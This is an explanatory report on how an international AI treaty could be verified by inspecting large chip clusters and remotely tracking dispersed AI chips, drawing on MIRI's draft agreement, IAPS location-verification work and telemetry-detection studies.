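# Combining inspected sites for large AI clusters with tracking of dispersed chips

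## What a combined regime is and what it has to verify

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised processors, usually called AI chips. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the development of such systems and check each other's compliance by accounting for the chips. States could move the chips into registered buildings that inspectors visit, or leave them with their owners and use hardware functions that let a distant authority check each chip's location and state. A combined regime uses inspection for large sets of chips and remote tracking for small sets.

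### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip does many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and its H100 model has become the standard against which others are compared. A cluster is a set of AI chips that are in one place or share a network, so they can work on one task.

The links between chips in a cluster matter nearly as much as the chips. Training creates or changes a model by processing large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. When many chips share the job, each typically works out corrections from its own portion of the data, then exchanges them with the others, which creates heavy traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats high-bandwidth links as essential for training frontier systems with current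 techniques, and describes a design in which a fixed group of chips can exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or write programs, needs much less traffic between chips. An authority that controls the links can therefore permit inference and hamper training, at least until developers get better at training over slow connections.

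Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals, or FLOP. The H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, equal to the speed of one H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that speed at 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 32 years to carry out 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would need about twelve days if they lost no time waiting for one another. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters can therefore serve as a limit on the size of secret training runs. Someone with a handful of chips could still attempt a forbidden run, but it would take years.

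### A cap on training, and why states would want to check it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would stop work towards it until developers can proceed safely, which they think may take decades. People would still be able to use today's AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold a veto over its decisions, and a technical body would coordinate verification.

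The core of the draft is a set of limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to report the run beforehand, with its code, its data and an estimate of its size. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility both have to approve it, and the technical body may then monitor it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and face no oversight.

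A stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. The technical body may exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions an estimate that developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the low limits. The first is that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The second is that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. The draft deals with this partly by restricting research on algorithms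 and partly by letting the technical body revise the limits. In an emergency, a revision can take effect immediately for thirty days.

A government that signed such a treaty would give up something valuable and would want to know that its rivals had done the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that if only one state takes care, it weakens its own AI industry and still faces the hazards from everyone else's systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also expect that if governments asked owners to hand in chips voluntarily, China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and vice versa. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state intent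 on cheating might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. That standard rules out many measures that would be adequate against an ordinary company.

Verification focuses on chips rather than models because code and model files are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the features that make computing power more tractable: frontier AI requires it, large installations are hard to conceal, sellers can withhold the hardware, and inspectors can count it. Its manufacture is also concentrated, with TSMC making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. These features don't reveal what a given chip is doing. But if a verifier can account for nearly all the chips and show that they are busy with something permitted, there is little room left for a secret training run.

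### Two ways to account for the chips

Inspection is the low-technology method. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, states declare their data centres and list the chips inside, and inspectors visit to check that a random sample is present. Cameras and perimeter controls guard against anyone removing chips between visits. New chips are registered at the factory, which is feasible because fewer than twenty plants make the leading ones. States could begin inspections at once, and gathering chips into fewer buildings would make them easier. Inspection is politically difficult because foreign inspectors need access to places that companies and armies regard as highly sensitive. It also does little about chips in undeclared buildings.

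Tracking through the chips themselves requires no visits. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key. Since a signal cannot outrun light, a quick reply puts an upper bound on the chip's distance, and the owner reveals only a rough location. The same kind of hardware could also attest to the software it runs, or stop working if an authority declines to renew its licence. All of this depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a capable state, and put adequately secure ones at least two years away. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

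Scher and colleagues also object to relying on the chips alone, because inspectors who do not know where a chip is cannot tell whether its owner is evading the remote check, for example by never installing the firmware it requires. This objection counts against using remote tracking to find chips in the first place, but it is weaker for chips that have already been found and registered. Scher and Thiergart recommend pursuing both methods because the two have different weaknesses.

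### The three parts of a combined regime

A combined regime inspects large clusters and tracks chips held in smaller numbers. The threshold is a cluster size measured in H100-equivalents. Clusters above it must be at declared sites, where inspectors can count the chips and check their use. Chips below it may stay where they are, such as in a university laboratory or a small company's server room, if they respond to location checks and provide any other attestation the regime requires.

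One candidate threshold comes from MIRI's draft, which requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Since April 2026 the draft has also required it for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, a change that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. It also notes that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so an ordinary household would fall well below the threshold.

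The main reason to divide the work this way is the number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. An inspectorate for AI chips might manage a similar number, but it could hardly make regular visits to every office that owns four H100s. Remote checks cost little per chip once the hardware exists. They are less trustworthy than inspections, but that matters less where each holding is small.

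For the regime to do its job, a verifier has to be able to establish four things:

1. Every cluster above the line is at a declared site.
2. The chips at declared sites are not doing prohibited training.
3. The chips below the line are where their registered holders say they are.
4. Small holdings are not working together as one large cluster.

This list adapts a scheme by Baker and colleagues, who separate checking the declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier must account for what known data centres do with their chips and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. They point out that a cheat will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch them, so the regime is about as good as its worst check. Their analysis covers only the use of thousands of chips over several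 months, partly because policing smaller uses could mean intruding on consumer hardware. It does include scattered chips under one controller once these add up to thousands, but a combined regime with its threshold at 16 would also have to notice small holdings that join up into a cluster of, say, fifty.

Undeclared chips are a problem for both site inspections and chip tracking, because inspectors have no address to visit and a chip without the tracking functions sends no replies. To find such chips, every arrangement of this kind needs intelligence services, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

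### Arrangements that resemble it

Several existing ideas also involve inspected sites, small holdings and secure chips, so they are easy to mistake for a combined regime.

MIRI's draft agreement is the proposal most likely to be mistaken for a combined regime. It has a dividing line and inspected sites, but it largely exempts chips below the line. For chips outside the declared clusters, Scher and colleagues ask only that states make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone is assembling a new cluster. They considered requiring formal registration of every such chip and sale but decided against it, because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and they expect whistleblowers to help expose new clusters. The technical body would track new chips from the factory until their installation in a declared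 cluster, and would have to authorise sales and transfers. Officials would do this tracking through records and observation, and the draft does not require chips in small holdings to produce any evidence about themselves. It does include on-chip functions among the tools that the technical body may use at declared sites.

Under MIRI's draft, the owner of ten H100s has no continuing duty to show where they are. Under a combined regime, the same owner would have to keep the chips responding to location checks. MIRI's choice is defensible if there really are few chips outside inspected sites and small holdings can do little harm individually. It looks weaker if someone can buy many small holdings and combine them, and monitoring sales would then offer little protection.

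A related regime treats inspected sites as a stopgap. Scher and colleagues say that centralising chips might be unnecessary if there were other ways to monitor them, but with present hardware they see no feasible alternative except destroying the chips. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a state that tampers but fears getting caught. Manufacturers would then have to produce the new chips or refit the old ones. After that, remote monitoring could replace inspected sites for clusters of every size. A combined regime might well arise as a stage on this path, but by definition it keeps the largest clusters under inspection however good the chips become.

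The third related approach applies several checks to the same chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, among them security features on the chip, devices that tap the cables between chips, and interviews with staff. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater has to defeat them all. A combined regime has much less of this redundancy, because chips below the line are usually subject only to the remote check. States could also require on-chip functions inside the declared sites, and probably should, but this would strengthen verification only above the line.

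*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the closest published proposal to a combined regime. It relies on a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can produce verifiable reports of what the chip has done. The scheme also includes a registry of chips, data centres and factories, and random on-site inspections. Aarne and Petrie suggest approximate location checks, and perhaps remotely disabling chips found away from their registered address. Clusters of chips without the secure processor would have to be reported or would be banned, depending on their size. Consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

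Aarne and Petrie's scheme includes nearly every component of a combined regime, but it sorts chips by a different criterion, mainly whether they carry the secure processor. Its size limits apply to clusters of chips without one, and it sets no size above which chips that have one must come under standing inspection. A data centre with 50,000 chips that carry the processor and a laboratory with eight would be subject to the same kinds of check.

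None of the proposals above sets out the full combination. The dividing line and the inspected sites come from MIRI's draft, the location checks from the designs that Scher and Thiergart review, and the registry and random inspection of individual chips from Aarne and Petrie. No published text contains the rule that joins these parts, under which the size of a holding decides whether its owner must admit inspectors or keep the chips responding to location checks. MIRI has drafted treaty articles for the declared sites, with deadlines and a procedure for transfers, but the tracking of small holdings exists only as engineering proposals for hardware that most of today's chips lack.

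## Inspected sites for the largest clusters

Article V of MIRI's draft treaty provides a procedure, with deadlines, for the inspected-site part of a combined regime. The procedure applies to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

### Bringing clusters into declared sites

Under the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, each state has 120 days from entry into force to find all such clusters on its territory, make an inventory and bring the chips into facilities declared to the technical body. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, the links between them, and any serial numbers or other identifiers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

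The sites have to be practical to inspect. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many buildings, the technical body can order it to consolidate further. Foreign inspectors would also observe the consolidation. They would check inventories against documents, accompany domestic officials during transfers, and have access to transport hubs.

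After that, a state that wants to move chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency the state can move the chips first but must report the move as soon as it can, and the technical body then checks what happened. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their supervised destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as faulty and install them somewhere else.

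The rule on transfers probably matters more than the register. A thousand H100s need only about twelve days for a forbidden run, so a cheat could remove them after one update of the register and return them before the next. Only continuous monitoring of the building would detect this.

In a combined regime, the transfer procedure would need a step that MIRI's draft lacks. A chip that leaves a declared site for a small laboratory passes from inspection to remote tracking, and someone has to make sure that one or the other always covers it. The technical body could, for instance, keep the transfer open until a location check confirms that the chip is at its new address.

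### Who keeps the chips, and how fast they move

Consolidation would leave most of the chips where they are. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually remain in place and in private hands, once they had monitoring equipment and adequate physical security. The owners could go on running existing models for their customers. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. For sizes in between, the draft's only general rule is that chips must leave any building that cannot be secured.

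A university with forty H100s would therefore still own its chips but lose physical control of them. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome. Governments could reduce the burden by buying the chips or by subsidising electricity for owners who move them. In the United States, the government could also take the chips by eminent domain, with compensation.

An earlier version of the draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), gave oversight to domestic governments and a new international agency. In the current version, the member states monitor the sites themselves and the technical body coordinates them, which suits two powers that would each rather trust their own inspectors.

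The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters, and an appendix to the draft in fact contains a slower schedule:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times in the last column apply to a cluster at the lower end of each range, with chips working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. Each class of cluster comes under monitoring at about the time its smallest clusters could have finished a forbidden run. A single 120-day deadline would be much too late for a site with 100,000 chips, which could finish such a run in under three hours. Officials and inspectors would therefore go to the largest data centres on the first day, partly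 to stop anyone from carrying chips out. Most AI chips are in relatively few buildings, so the early deadlines would cover most of the world's computing power even though most clusters would still be unregistered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged process also gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors then have to confirm that the register is accurate and stays accurate. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this as a problem with well-established solutions. Nuclear arms control has long relied on inspecting buildings and equipment. Inspectors can compare a data centre with its design, check the identity and wiring of the hardware, and then monitor the doors and other points that equipment has to pass through. They would be needed intensively at first,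 and would later return at random, when they suspected something, or when the owner wanted to replace equipment.

Between visits, inspectors could rely on seals and sensors for much of the monitoring. Harack and colleagues mention cameras, acoustic detectors and accelerometers, which can detect someone opening a rack without revealing what the chips compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities similarly, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

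Random sampling detects large diversions of chips much more easily than small ones. If an owner declares 100,000 chips and secretly removes 1,000, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. For the same chance, they need to check nearly 3,000 if the owner has removed 100, and about 16,000 if the owner has removed 17, which is just enough to form a cluster above MIRI's threshold. Sampling would therefore do little to stop an owner from removing one small cluster at a time, and the regime would depend on monitoring exits.

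Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect. MIRI's draft allows more automated monitoring there and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues worry that other parties might see this as unfair. A bigger worry is that a government planning a secret training run would naturally put it where inspectors have the least access. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. This would keep the location secret and the contents under observation, if the monitors could resist tampering by a state that had plenty of time alone with them.

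### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

An accurate count of the chips does not establish whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Article VII of the draft lists several ways to find out, including resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. If the technical body judges that the available methods give too little assurance, the chips have to stay off, so their owners bear the burden of inadequate verification technology.

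One fairly simple method relies on the heavy traffic that training needs between chips. Inspectors cap the data rate between groups of chips but leave the links within each group fast, so that a group can still run a model too large for one chip. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the traffic in training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each training step would require a group to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes, or roughly 100 gigabytes per second with a step every ten seconds or so. For inference, the paper assumes a group of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at two bytes per token. That group needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, tens of thousands of times less than in training.

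They then built a small prototype with two servers joined by an ordinary Ethernet link, each containing two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s during a training run and about 10 kB/s during inference, roughly 100,000 times less. In further training runs, with two different kinds of language model, the averages reached 2 to 3 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s for this setup. Text, image and video generation all stayed below it, though image generation peaked at about 700 kB/s. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for this. For example, a trusted server could check the model before passing it on.

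They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method for slow connections. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which their monitor easily distinguished from inference.

The result supports an alarm more than a cap. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary training run would have needed nearly four months just to move its data, while the DiLoCo run would have needed about 28 hours. A developer could reduce this time further by combining results less often or compressing them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that such advances may eventually bring training below the limit.

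A test on four chips is enough to show that the difference in traffic exists on real hardware and that cheap software can measure it, but not that the difference holds in a production data centre, where developers divide a large model among dozens of chips in several ways at once. The figure of 1 MB/s shouldn't go into a treaty, because by the prototype's own arithmetic, a busy group of 72 chips would need more than that for legitimate work. The monitor also took readings only every 15 seconds and ran on machines controlled by the party under inspection, which could falsify the results. This last weakness is easier to fix at an inspected site than elsewhere, since inspectors can require slow cables and check that nobody has added faster ones.

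More seriously, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test two methods that developers use to improve existing models. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and most of the computation is inference. The other is LoRA, which trains only a small set of parameters and so has less data to exchange. MIRI's draft would limit such further training to 10^23 FLOP, and a traffic cap may be weakest against violations of this limit.

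A cap also does nothing about training inside a group. At the speed assumed in MIRI's schedule, 72 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months without sending anything to another group. To prevent this, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need a way to tell what the chips inside them are doing.

### Recognising training from a chip's readings

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is. The readings contain no customer data and no part of the model, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

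The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, nearly half of which Rahman and Tajdari had disguised as something else. The other runs included inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to detect training from short stretches of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time. It also recognised undisguised work almost perfectly on a type of chip that they had left out of its examples, which is useful for a regime that must handle new hardware.

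The more relevant test is against someone trying to hide. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved the classifier against them. The disguises included slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To estimate how accurate the classifier would be on new kinds of disguise, they repeatedly left one family of disguises out of its training examples and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier and at least 99.6% for training spread over several chips.

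In the last round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of the classifier. The evader could then split four seconds of training across two five-second windows, so that neither window looked mostly like training. It could also run the classifier alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the classifier became more likely to flag it. Such tactics succeeded up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari added some of these tactics to the examples the classifier learned from, it caught 43% to 87% of the cases that used a tactic it had not seen. An inspectorate would have to guard its classifier closely and expect to keep updating it.

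For large declared sites, the good results on several chips matter most, because a forbidden run there would have to escape notice on many chips for days or weeks. Hiding a little training among a lot of inference would also make the run take far longer. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and false alarms could become a problem at large sites. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of legitimate work. If the same rate held at a site with 100,000 chips running inference, about 3,000 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Inspectors would have to look for patterns that persisted across many chips, or set a higher threshold for alarms and miss more real training.

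Rahman and Tajdari believe that energy use can help inspectors detect training, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as merely processing it, and the extra computation uses extra energy. But this comparison is for a given amount of text, and a power meter measures only total consumption. An owner could attribute high consumption to heavy customer demand, unless inspectors had an independent record of how much work customers had requested.

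Two designs that MIRI summarises could supply part of that record. Naci Cankaya and co-workers propose putting a device on every cable into and out of a facility. The device would take digital fingerprints of all the traffic and store them outside the site, without giving auditors the contents. Auditors could later ask the owner for selected data and check that they match the fingerprints. In the second design, Cankaya shows that an auditor who knows the details of the owner's setup can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware. Auditors could then rerun a sample of the declared requests, and energy use well beyond what the declared requests needed would need an explanation.

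The classifier also assumes that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the machines could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari call for protected hardware that reads the values, signs them, and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. They leave open whether engineers can build this. At a declared site, inspectors could partly make up for the lack of such hardware by installing their own meters on the power supply and comparing them with what the chips report, but they couldn't rely on such meters in an office they never visit. Rahman and Tajdari did something similar on a desktop computer, using a smart plug to check the chip's power readings.

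### How much states could verify

Harack and colleagues consider the whole problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make a given number of chips more dangerous. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even this work in detail. Under these assumptions, they conclude that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort (five in their summary table).

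Part of their caution is now outdated. In 2025 they wrote that even detailed power data from inside a data centre was not enough to reliably identify the type of work, whether or not anyone was trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari have since reliably identified it on machines with up to eight chips, using other readings as well as power. How to secure the readings remains unsolved, and this is the harder problem when the adversary is a state.

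For that problem, Harack and colleagues put much of their hope in equipment outside the AI chips. Nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government can't rule out that its rival has hidden something inside. But rivals could inspect a simple network device, or manufacture it together using older production methods that both understand. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new functions on AI chips would take years to design and spread.

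The devices would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of data that fix what a computation contained without revealing it. The owner would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and still guarded. Programs there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and check whether the computation had followed the rules, and the other side would learn only the result. Some recent AI chips could produce the commitments themselves using existing security features, so states could run both versions in parallel. But the neutral data centre is still an idea, and Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for one still needs research.

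A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to start with cruder measures. Inspectors could count chips, restrict cables and watch doors. Where these measures could not rule out training, they would have to apply MIRI's rule and keep the chips switched off.

### Sites that nobody declared

Even perfect monitoring of declared sites cannot establish that there are no others. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetry in the burden of proof, because a state can show inspectors what happens in a given building but can hardly show them that no other exists. Domestic authorities would also do much of the search for clusters, and Scher and colleagues recognise that a government could sabotage its own search.

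Declared sites help indirectly, since every chip accounted for is one less for a secret project. Inspectors can compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and look for a shortfall. But a small percentage of a large stock can still be a dangerous number of chips. If a state had bought a million H100-equivalents and inspectors had found 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours.

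The records themselves may be much less accurate than that. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret factory would add chips that appear in no sales record, though Harack and colleagues point out that it would compete with the state's known factories for money and skilled staff.

Besides intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, electricity use is one of the more promising sources of evidence of hidden sites, at least large ones. Even rough data about a national grid could reveal an undeclared data centre, according to Harack and colleagues, but governments regard detailed maps of their grids as sensitive. A cheat could also hide the chips in a building that already has a reason to use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that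 nobody has turned one into a data centre.

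## Location checks on dispersed chips

For chips below the dividing line, the verifier would have a register of who holds them and where, and would need evidence that the register is accurate. Most work on such evidence comes from efforts to enforce American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and officials want to know, for example, whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still in Malaysia.

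*Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the method that later proposals mostly rely on. It compares three ways to locate a chip. The chip could find its own position by GPS, but a cheat can fake the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment, and real signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. It could report nearby phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses, but a cheat can fake these cheaply too. Or it could answer timed messages from servers in known places, which is the least precise method but the hardest to cheat.

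### Distance from delay

The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, meaning a server whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

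The number has to be random and new each time. Otherwise the owner could collect signed answers in advance and store them on a computer near the landmark.

The formula for the last step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 100 km to the possible distance, so a chip that answers in 3 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. It may be much closer, since the measured time includes signing the reply and any delays along the route.

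IAPS gives an example using a landmark in Osaka and real network times. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. (Part of North Korea is within that range, but its internet connections are too poor for such a fast reply.) A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. This result doesn't rule out China, so an investigator has a reason to look further, but a chip in Tokyo with a bad connection could produce the same reading.

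The distance limits also depend on the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. This makes every distance limit 50% larger. The check could then show only that the chip in Tokyo is within 1,400 km of Osaka, an area that includes part of north-eastern China, so the chip would fail without having moved. Based on some experiments with real network times, IAPS expected failures of this kind in perhaps more than half of cases.

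Adding landmarks reduces the problem. IAPS estimates that a few dozen ordinary servers used as landmarks would cover the world well enough to detect smuggling, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Ways to defeat the check

A decoy at the registered address works only if the owner has copied the private key out of the chip. Without the key, the decoy would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature, so the measured delay would include the trip to the real chip and back. IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably hold the keys after a firmware update, but leaves the detailed design to others. This protection may be enough against a smuggler, but it is much less reassuring against a state with a good laboratory, which might extract the keys.

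Network routing can also make location checks less precise, even when nobody is cheating. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks and often takes long detours. In one case IAPS describes, data from Moscow travelled 11,050 km to reach New York, which is about 7,500 km away. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. By the formula, a chip that took 356 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Seoul could be anywhere on Earth.

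Engineers can get a better estimate by having the landmarks time each other to learn how slow each route normally is, but the result is then a statistical guess that a cheat can manipulate. An owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An owner can also make a chip seem closer by renting dark fibre, spare cable that carries only the customer's traffic and avoids the usual detours. A line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is not much for someone hiding a data centre.

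Dark fibre defeats the calibrated guess but not the simple distance limit, which is already calculated for a straight cable with no waiting. A verifier who expects serious cheating should use the simple limit and refuse to clear any chip that answers too slowly. This approach needs a denser network of landmarks so that honest owners can pass.

Those landmarks need protection as well. An attacker who controls one can make it report any time they choose, and IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. For export controls, the United States can mostly avoid this by placing landmarks in friendly countries. A treaty that covered chips in both China and the United States would need landmarks close to those chips, so each country would have to host servers that the other relied on. A combined regime would already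 have guarded buildings in both countries where inspectors could install landmarks. But large data centres are often far from the cities where most small holdings would be.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip may fail to respond to a location check because it is broken, in storage or switched off, because a firewall blocks the challenge, or because someone has moved it to a hidden cluster. A missing response therefore proves only that the verifier has no current evidence about the chip. IAPS suggests that regulators investigate chips that have never reported or have stopped reporting. This requires a registry of the chips that should respond, because without one regulators would not notice that a chip was missing.

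A combined regime could extend to dispersed chips the rule that MIRI's draft applies to broken chips at declared sites. A chip that stopped responding to location checks would count as missing until its owner reconnected it or showed it to an inspector. Owners would need some time to do this, but the delay would be harmless for a single small holding, since a forbidden training run would take two years on 16 H100s.

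The total number of silent chips is more worrying. Suppose a country has 200,000 dispersed H100s and 1% of them are silent at any time for ordinary reasons. If those 2,000 chips were all in one building, they could carry out 10^24 operations in about six days. The verifier would have to track the number of silent chips across the country and investigate quickly when it rose, as well as following up with individual owners. Chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence would help, because an owner whose chip stayed silent would lose the use of it.

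### One country or one building

Critics and supporters of location checks agree that the checks don't reveal what a chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants the checks, presents this limit as a privacy safeguard, since the check confirms only a chip's approximate region.

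Knowing which region a chip is in may be enough for export controls. In a combined regime, the verifier also has to know that small holdings have not been brought together into one large cluster, and the time a chip takes to reply is a poor way to check this. An owner can slow the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the delay shows only the maximum distance between the chip and the point that queried it. To show that two holdings are apart, the verifier has to show that each is close to a different place. If the check places every chip within 10 km of its registered address, two holdings whose addresses are less than 20 km apart could still be in the same room.

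The check is far weaker with the single landmark in Osaka, because every chip that passed the 933 km test could be in one warehouse in Nagoya.

According to IAPS, the best published methods have a median error below 10 km if there are plenty of well-placed landmarks, but even that is too coarse to detect chips being gathered within a city. If twenty laboratories in one city each had ten H100s, below a dividing line of 16, someone could move all 200 chips to a warehouse 10 km away. The round trip to any landmark would change by at most about a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary variations in internet traffic would easily hide. All the chips would still respond from the right city, and together they could complete a forbidden run in about 58 days. IAPS considers it impractical to detect large clusters when the uncertainty is more than several kilometres.

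More precise timing could narrow down a chip's location. A landmark inside the registered building would get the chip's answer almost immediately, but the system would need to be accurate to a microsecond to tell that building from one 100 metres away. The time the chip takes to sign would have to be just as predictable. The owner could also move the landmark along with the chips, unless it were sealed to the building.

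IAPS points out that a sudden rise or fall in a chip's usual delay may also mean that somebody has moved it. If the delays for twenty holdings changed within a month, and the holdings then showed nearly identical delays to every landmark, the verifier would have good reason to suspect that they were sharing a connection. A careful cheater could keep the old internet connections and route the traffic through them, which would add only a tiny delay. Signed reports from the chips about what they are connected to would be better evidence, if the hardware could produce them reliably.

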